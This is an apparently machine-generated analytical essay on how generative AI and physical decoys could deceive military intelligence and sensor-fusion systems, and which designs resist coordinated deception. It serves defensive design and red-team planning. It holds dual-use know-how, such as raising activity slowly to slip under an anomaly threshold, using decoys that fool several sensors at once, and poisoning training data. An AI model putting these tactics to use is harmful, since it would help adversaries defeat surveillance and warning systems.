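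The National's *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature* (2026) reports that OpenAI and two other firms had adopted Google's mark by May. It also quotes a user note on X claiming that the mark covered only the AI-made part of a Google Earth picture, less than a quarter of the image in tested examples. A deceiver might exploit the mark by making a trivial AI edit to a genuine picture, so that a checker dismisses the whole picture as false.

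### What a consistent story costs

Generative AI could make consistent forgeries easier to produce by helping the forger keep track of details. Every item in a false story has to agree with every other, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. In 1944, Allied planners had to keep track of what each double agent had already told Germany. A language model can write every item from one timeline and compare each new item with all the earlier ones. It will make mistakes, but the forger can easily run the comparison again.

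Easier forgery makes agreement between published items weaker evidence that a report is true. Suppose a convincing photograph used to accompany 90 percent of true reports of damage and 1 percent of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 90. If forgers can now supply one for 30 percent of false reports, the ratio falls to 3. A post, a photograph and a document, each with a ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 27 if they were independent. But if a forger who makes one always makes all three, the combined ratio is at most 3.

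The opposing argument is that each forged item also has to agree with evidence the forger can't see. The table is based on the assumption that each item independently has a 5 percent chance of contradicting something the analyst already has, such as an unpublished satellite picture or an intercepted call.

| Items in the false story | Pairs that must agree | Chance of at least one outside contradiction |
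|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 190 | 64% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 92% |

Generative AI makes it easier to keep the pairs consistent. It can also help a forger check his story against public records such as weather reports and old maps, which would bring the 5 percent down, but he can't use it to find out what a secret satellite photographed that morning.

The table overstates the risk of detection for a forger whose items all make the same claim. If fifty items describe the same explosion, one picture of the intact building refutes them all, but without that picture they may all go undetected. Vague items are safer still, since a post about "a loud bang last night" contradicts almost no other evidence, but they also give the forger's story almost no support.

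The comparison also costs money. CJR reports that Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single high-resolution picture. At $300 each, one picture for every fake in the Times's count would cost $33,000, which an intelligence service can easily afford but a small newsroom can't.

### Trusted feeds and physical sensors

A forger needs access to a trusted feed as well as realistic content, and ordinary business relationships sometimes provide it. According to The Decoder's article on war footage, pictures from the agency SalamPix reached German image databases through a French agency, Abaca Press. Der Spiegel later removed several that were very likely AI-generated, and Die Zeit, Stern and other outlets were also affected. An Iranian photographer admitted to supplying images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling their source. As with Curveball's many reports, any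 agreement between these outlets came from a single supplier.

The supplier can also alter the picture. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a Dutch company once sold it a doctored image of Volkel, an air base in the Netherlands. A digital signature from the seller wouldn't have exposed this, because a signature proves who supplied a file, not whether its content is true.

Generative AI can hide sites on a map without the blurring that gives them away. The Russian mapping service Yandex once blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey, which revealed where they were. A generated patch of farmland would attract less attention. Analysts could still find it by comparing the map with one from a company in another country, if they had a reason to look there.

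Existing records are harder to forge. A model could write years of plausible voyages for an invented tanker like the Khat Shekan, but the forger would also have to insert them into archives that rival tracking companies stored long ago. Similarly, the Tehran Times forgery failed because the old picture was still available.

A sensor that the victim controls is even harder to deceive. It records light, heat or radio waves, so a generated file has no effect unless someone breaks into the system behind the sensor. Otherwise, the forger needs something physical, such as a decoy or a transmitter.

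Radio traffic is a partial exception. In 1944, the Allies needed real operators to send messages for their fictional army. Software could now write and speak the messages of hundreds of imaginary operators. But listening stations can also measure where a transmission comes from, so someone would still have to move transmitters as a real army would.

### Who has been fooled

DW, AFP and The Decoder describe cases in which social media users and news organisations were deceived. None of these cases shows an intelligence service accepting an AI-made forgery. This is limited reassurance, because a service that had been fooled would have good reason to keep quiet.

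The Federation of American Scientists' author thinks that doctored images on a mapping platform wouldn't fool another country's military intelligence. This is his judgment, not a test result, and it is most convincing for states with their own satellites. A state that depends on others for images has fewer ways to check them and can lose access suddenly, as Ukraine did in 2025 when the United States temporarily cut it off from imagery the American government had bought.

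Forgeries can also make people doubt things that are true. PolitiFact describes an X account that wrongly accused The New York Times of publishing an AI-made picture of crowds in Tehran. In another case, Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloody backpack and linked it to the bombing of a girls' school in Minab. The bombing was real, and preliminary investigations found that the United States was probably responsible. One expert told PolitiFact that exposing the forgery gave an argument to people who denied that the bombing had happened.

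An automated system could make the same mistake if it lowered its confidence in a claim whenever it found a forgery supporting it. An adversary could then discredit a true report by planting a crude forgery that agreed with it. Unless the analyst knows who made the forgery and why, the system should give it a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the weight of the other evidence unchanged.

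## Which designs resist coordinated deception

Someone has to recognise a forgery before it can be given a likelihood ratio of 1, so a design also has to cope with the forgeries and decoys that nobody recognises. A fair way to compare designs is to count the separate things a deceiver must control before the system reaches a false conclusion, and to estimate the resources he needs to control them. Each of these things is a point of control, such as a decoy, a transmitter, a data link, a supplier or a model.

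### Voting

The simplest design reports an object if at least k of n sensors detect it. To fabricate an object, the deceiver has to control k sensors. To hide one, he has to suppress n − k + 1, which leaves only k − 1 to report it. The table shows three rules for five sensors. The last two columns give each rule's performance without a deceiver, if each sensor independently flags 90 percent of launchers and 10 percent of other vehicles.

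| Votes required | Sensors to control to fabricate | Sensors to suppress to hide | Launchers reported | Other vehicles reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 59% | 0.001% |

If all five sensors must detect a launcher before the system reports it, a crew can stay hidden by defeating whichever one is easiest, perhaps by switching off a radio. The rule also misses 41 percent of the launchers whose crews do nothing to hide.

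With five sensors, the number an attacker must deceive to fabricate an event and the number needed to hide one always add up to six. Requiring more votes (a higher k) therefore makes fabrication harder but hiding easier. Raising both numbers by one takes two more sensors, as control theorists found for correcting false readings. A service can, however, use different values of k for different actions. It might send a drone on one vote but require four before warning ministers.

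These counts are correct only if no single deception can change more than one vote. If three of the five sensors are cameras, one painted decoy can supply three votes, and the 3-of-5 rule offers no more protection against fabrication than a single camera. The designer therefore has to find both the smallest set of points of control that delivers enough votes and the set that is easiest for an adversary to exploit, which may be different. A camouflage net and radio silence are two points of control, but using both is far easier than breaking into one secure network.

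### Different physics and separate models

When sensors respond to different physical properties, a deceiver has to imitate more than one property. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), a paper on protecting the messages that cars exchange, recommends adding sensors that an attacker can't reach by the same route.

Combining sensors fails to protect against deception when one object has the properties needed to deceive several of them. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and others in which adversarial objects interfered with lidar, camera and radar at the same time. All three sensors respond to an object's shape and surface, but a radio receiver does not.

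Separate models keep a false input from altering how the system interprets a true one, but the scores they pass on also need a limit. Yang and colleagues tested a form of late fusion that averaged three models' scores for a road scene. The system averaged the scores before converting them to confidences, so they had no fixed maximum. With one of the three inputs under attack, average precision for cars, a detection score out of 100, fell from 93.6 to between 3.1 and 12.6, which was as bad as merging features.

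The term "late fusion" can also refer to an ordinary feature merge. Zhou and colleagues apply it to the depth model DORN, which has separate encoders but joins their features before it estimates depth. Vertical motion blur in the camera image raised DORN's error from 2.4 to 10.3. An agency therefore has to check what each model passes on and whether the fusion step limits it.

A deceiver can also exploit the fusion step. Jacob Simpson (2020), writing for The Forge, an Australian Defence website, describes a future intelligence system in which a separate model processes each type of data and another model fuses the results. If the fusion model has learned from examples how much weight to give each feed, a deceiver who understands it may not need to fool most of the other models.

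### A cap on each source's influence

Discounting every source limits its effect on a probability. He, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks*, apply a similar limit to estimates of position and other physical quantities. Each sensor predicts its next reading and then corrects its estimate by

correction = k × (reading − prediction), with k = min(1, β / |reading − prediction|)

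A reading close to the prediction counts in full, but one far from it can move the estimate by at most the cap, β. The sensors then exchange estimates with their neighbours and adjust them toward agreement.

Suppose five sensors track a parked vehicle, fully average their estimates, and cap each sensor's correction at 2 kilometres. Two false sensors always report a position far to the east, which together pulls the average east by 0.8 kilometres at each step. The three intact sensors pull back harder as the error grows, and the estimate settles 1.33 kilometres off. With three false sensors, the two intact ones can't offset the pull even at the cap, so the estimate eventually drifts east by 0.4 kilometres at every step, without limit.

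He and colleagues prove that the filter's error stays bounded if at most a known number of sensors give false readings at any moment and the filter's settings meet a condition. Unlike most of the theory on secure estimation, their proof allows the attacker to switch from one set of sensors to another. The attacker can also choose any false values, so the bound holds even if the attacker knows how the filter works.

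Capping how far each update can move the estimate also slows the filter's response to real surprises. A launcher can drive 16 kilometres between satellite passes 24 minutes apart. If the filter expected it to stay parked, a 2-kilometre cap means the estimate needs eight updates, or more than three hours, to catch up, even when all five sensors report the new position correctly. A higher cap shortens the delay but lets a deceiver move the estimate further with each update.

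### Checks between inputs

A model can also check for an input that is inconsistent with the others, instead of limiting every input. Yang and colleagues added a small network that compares the features from three inputs and estimates the probability that each one is false, or that none is. The model then merges the features in four ways, once with all three inputs and three times with a different input left out, and gives the most weight to the version without the suspected input. The team trained the added parts on attacks and left the networks that process each input unchanged.

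The table shows average precision for cars on the public KITTI driving recordings.

| Fusion method | No attack | Camera attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features merged, normal training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Scores averaged, normal training | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Trained to find the false input | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |

The defence removed most of the damage but lowered performance on normal data by about three points. The team designed the attacks with full knowledge of the defence, so the result is much stronger than one from a test with old attacks. The network detected the altered input in 93.5 to 98.2 percent of cases.

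Comparing inputs works only if they contain overlapping information. In the kitchen videos, where sound, motion and pictures often contain different information, the network identified the altered input in 73 to 89 percent of cases. It also wrongly flagged a third of the unaltered clips. An optical image and a radio intercept of the same launcher overlap even less, so the comparison would probably be harder for a similar network.

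The road test is easier than real deception because each attack changed one input and left the others clean. A physical object that misleads the camera image may also corrupt the stereo depth map, which comes from a pair of cameras. The network also cannot indicate that two inputs are false. If two of the three showed the same false scene, the model might discard the intact one because it disagreed with them. Yang and colleagues left attacks on several inputs for later work.

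Training a model on attacks against one channel can make it less resistant to attacks on others, according to research reported in *Safety in Embodied AI*. The proposed remedy was to train on attacks against several channels. Tu and colleagues tested training that used objects designed to mislead both camera and lidar.

Checks with fixed rules have the same limit. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* describes a check that compares messages from other vehicles with a car's own sensor readings. Earlier tests of a system called PhyScout showed that such a check works when an attacker spoofs GPS but not lidar or radar. According to the paper, an attacker who also manipulates the car's sensors can pass the check.

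In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested how often matching false images and lidar points deceive a model. They inserted 200 false cars and 200 false pedestrians into recorded road scenes, each with a picture and a matching cluster of lidar points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The model accepted 176 of the cars and 166 of the pedestrians, or 85.5 percent in total. A false object counted as accepted if the model gave it the intended label and position with a confidence above 0.5.

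The experiment is weaker evidence than its success rate suggests. The detector was again PointPillars, and Khan and Hasan don't report how many phantoms it accepted when only the lidar data were false, so the matching picture may have contributed little. They also tested no defence. But the result does show that the model had no effective way to reject false objects that looked right in its data.

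### Checks over time

Analysts exposed the disguised Soviet bunkers by comparing images over time. A program can do the same by learning what is normal at a site and flagging changes.

Simpson describes two ways to defeat such a program. A deceiver who learns that it treats a sudden rise in transport flights as a sign of attack can keep the number of flights just below the threshold. If the program keeps learning from new data, he can also raise the number slowly until it treats the higher level as normal.

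Suppose a program raises an alarm when a week's flights exceed the average of the previous four weeks by 20 percent. A base that normally has 100 flights a week could increase that number by 5 percent every week without triggering the alarm, because each week's total would be only about 13 percent above the average. After 15 weeks it would have 208 flights a week. Comparing each week with a fixed record from a year earlier would reveal the increase but also flag many innocent changes.

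Simpson doesn't test these tactics, and neither does research on vehicles. Khan and colleagues' review found no study of attacks that degrade perception gradually. Testing a defence only against sudden attacks therefore doesn't show whether it would withstand the gradual ones that patient states could attempt.

### What certified models guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe what they call the first certified defence for models with several kinds of input. The proof holds even if an attacker knows the whole model and alters every input at once, as long as they change no more than a set number of pixels or frames in each.

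To recognise the emotion in a video clip, the method gives the model a random sample of 5 of the 108 picture frames and 1,000 of the 79,380 sound frames. It does this 100 times, with a new sample each time, and takes the most common answer. An attacker who alters a few frames can influence only the samples that contain at least one of them.

If an attacker alters eight picture frames and eight sound frames, a random sample misses all of them 61 percent of the time, so the attack can change at most 39 percent of the answers. Each changed answer can move a vote from the leading answer to another, so the leading answer is safe if it is ahead by at least 78 percentage points. The correct answer led by that much on more than 40 percent of the test clips. An older method, adapted from models with one input, could not guarantee the correct answer against this attack for any clip.

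With ten altered frames of each kind, the certified share fell to zero because 100 samples can't establish the required 93-point lead at the team's confidence level, even if all 100 agree. This result doesn't show that an attack succeeded. More samples would help a little, but with these settings the required lead passes 100 points at 12 frames of each kind, so no number of samples could certify that many.

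For road scenes, Wang and colleagues certify the label of each pixel, again provided that only a limited number of pixels in the colour and depth images are altered. Neither certificate covers a decoy, which appears in every frame that shows the scene. A certified launcher detector could be immune to small changes in its data files and still mistake an inflatable launcher for a real one every time.

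Other certificates are narrower. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that certification suits individual components, such as the network that processes an image, under changes of limited size. Certifying the fusion of several inputs and the text a model then generates remains difficult. One obstacle, according to *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024), is that a model that relies mostly on one input is easy to attack through that input. The paper proposes a training method that addresses this reliance and so raises certified robustness.

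Among these defences, *MMCert* and the capped filter have proofs that cover an informed attacker who falsifies several inputs. Both proofs hold only if the attacker stays within a limit that the defender has to choose, and the attacker can exceed it.

### Looking when the deceiver doesn't expect it

A deceiver can save effort if he knows the sensors' schedule. Suppose a decoy's crew can run its heater and transmitter for only eight hours a day. If all the satellites pass within those eight hours, the decoy always looks active. If there were three looks at random times instead, the chance that all three fell within those hours would be only about 4 percent (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3), so at least one would very likely come when the decoy was cold and silent.

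Collecting at unpredictable times makes deception harder without adding a sensor, but it requires drones, aircraft or satellites whose schedules can be changed. It also does little against a decoy that works without power, such as a metal reflector. A cold, silent vehicle may be a real launcher whose crew is asleep, so the extra observations help only if real launchers behave differently from decoys.

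Active sensors can make their signals unpredictable. A radar might choose each pulse at random from 16 patterns. A spoofer who has to transmit before he receives the pulse would guess four in a row correctly only once in 65,536 attempts on average. He can instead record each pulse and send back a copy, but the copy leaves late, so the phantom normally appears farther away than his transmitter. Random pulses don't expose a decoy fitted with a reflector, because the reflector returns every pattern correctly and at the right moment.

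### Signed data

A digital signature is a code that a sensor computes from its data and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing a single pixel makes the check fail. An intruder on the network must then also steal the key or take over the sensor, so the attack requires one more point of control. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* recommends a related measure, in which hardware in the sensor checks the sensor's output for tampering before the detection software receives it.

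Signatures don't help against decoys, because a satellite can correctly sign its picture of an inflatable launcher. In ship tracking, signed AIS messages would make it hard to broadcast another ship's identity or invent a ship like the Khat Shekan. But they wouldn't stop a crew from falsifying its own position, because the crew's transponder holds the signing key.

Authenticating satellite navigation is harder still. A receiver can check that a message came from a real satellite, but an attacker can record genuine messages and rebroadcast them late. The delay changes the position the receiver calculates, even though the messages are unaltered. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review of sensor defences, lists other measures that make consistent spoofing harder, including comparing several receivers, checking against an independent physical reference, and linking the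 receiver to motion sensors.

### When a person should look

Disagreement between sensors can trigger human review. In the earlier search for 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, requiring all three sensors to flag a vehicle misses 27 launchers. If analysts also review every vehicle with exactly two flags, they check about 290 vehicles, 24 of which are missed launchers. This is a manageable amount of review and recovers most of the missed launchers, provided the analysts can tell them from the other vehicles.

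A deceiver can exploit this rule by creating disagreement. Adding 900 decoys that fool two of the three channels would send about 670 more vehicles to the analysts and more than triple their work.

Coordinated deception, by contrast, produces no disagreement between sensors. If the 900 decoys fool all three channels, 739 vehicles have three flags, and a review triggered by conflict would skip all of them. The service can address this by also reviewing a random sample of the cases in which its sensors agree. Of 20 vehicles chosen from the 739, about 18 would turn out not to be launchers, compared with two or three if there were no decoys, so a single batch would be enough to make the difference obvious.

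The sample is useful only if the reviewers obtain new evidence, such as images from a drone flown close enough to show a seam in the fabric. If they only re-examine the three reports that misled the software, they may approve all 20.

### Two designs for finding a launcher

Suppose an agency is choosing between two designs. Design A uses four optical satellites and one radar satellite, and one backbone processes all five feeds. Design B uses one optical satellite, one radar satellite and a radio receiver, and each feed has its own model. Each design reports a launcher if a majority of its feeds detect one.

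| What the deceiver faces | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to fabricate a launcher | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Votes to suppress to hide one | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Signatures to imitate to fabricate a launcher | 1 | 2 |
| Models to fool | 1 | 2 |
| Independent points of control | 1 | 2 |

Design B is harder to fool with a decoy, although Design A looks safer by vote count. In Design A, a decoy that looks right gets the votes of all four optical satellites, which is enough to deceive the system. A weakness in the backbone may affect all five feeds, which would also be enough. In Design B, the same decoy gets only one vote, so the deceiver also needs a convincing radar echo or a transmitter.

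Design B has a smaller advantage than one would expect from its three separate feeds. If an inflatable decoy imitates both appearance and radar echo, as the manufacturer Inflatech claims its products do, one purchase of $10,000 to $100,000 supplies both votes. Hiding a launcher also takes two measures, but a net and radio silence may be enough, and both are cheap. In either design, an intruder who can change the final result needs to control only one point, so the agency has to protect the fusion computer separately.

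Design B also has several ordinary disadvantages. Assume again that each feed flags 90 percent of launchers and 10 percent of other vehicles, and that a fifth of Design A's errors affect all its feeds at once. Assume also that each satellite passes every two hours, with the passes evenly spaced, and that each picture costs $300.

| In normal use | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| False targets among 9,900 other vehicles | about 240 | about 280 |
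| Launchers missed, of 100 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Launchers missed if crews keep radio silence | 2 or 3 | 19 |
| Time between pictures | 24 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Cost of pictures per day | $18,000 | $7,200 |
| Models to train and maintain | 1 | 3 |

Design A would therefore do better in a test without a deceiver, even though it is easier to deceive. The longest gap matters too, because a launcher can drive 40 kilometres in an hour. The owner of Design B would spend less on pictures but would also have to pay for receivers and three sets of labelled training examples, which could cost more than the amount saved.

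Under cloud, Design A has only its radar satellite, so it can't reach the three votes it needs. Design B still has two feeds, but both must then detect the launcher, so the crew can hide by keeping silent.

An agency that is more worried about fake launchers than hidden ones should prefer Design B. If it mainly needs to track launchers that move quickly and don't transmit by radio, Design A may find more of them, at least until the other side studies the design.

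### What a red team should test

Khan and colleagues found that researchers who expose a weakness in one sensor often recommend adding fusion without testing whether it would stop the attack. Before an agency calls a pipeline resistant to deception, a red team, which plays the adversary to find weaknesses, should try to deceive the whole pipeline, from the scene to the alert.

The team should start by falsifying each input alone, then every pair, then every larger group, keeping the false inputs in each group consistent with one another. It should test each group twice, once trying to fabricate launchers and once trying to hide them. Five inputs form 31 possible groups, counting single inputs, so the team would need 62 tests. Comparing the results for single inputs and larger groups would show whether coordination made the deception work, a comparison missing from Khan and Hasan's experiment.

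People testing a design need full knowledge of it, including its defences, and time to adapt when an attack fails. Adding a second group without that knowledge can show how much of the protection comes from secrecy. Some tests have to use real objects, because altered files can't show whether a decoy's heater, reflectors and transmitter fool the sensors in the field.

The team should test slow attacks separately. Over several months, it could shift the normal pattern of activity at a test site in small steps and record when the system or its users detect the change. The team should also plant false examples in a copy of the training data. Simpson points out that designers will have to simulate much of the data for future wars, and that an adversary can influence the beliefs on which they base the simulation.

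The team should choose the conditions for its attacks as carefully as its tactics. The attack on Baidu's positioning system worked best when the filter's position estimate was least certain, so the team should attack when cloud blocks the optical satellites, a feed arrives late, or the analysts already have a backlog. It should also measure false alarms in ordinary traffic, because operators may switch off a check that constantly interrupts them.

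The test should report the smallest and cheapest set of points of control that deceived the system, with separate results for fabricating and hiding. A success rate needs more caution, because even if 30 attempts of one kind all fail, the true rate could still be almost 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If an adversary had 900 decoys, the system could then mistake about 90 of them for launchers.
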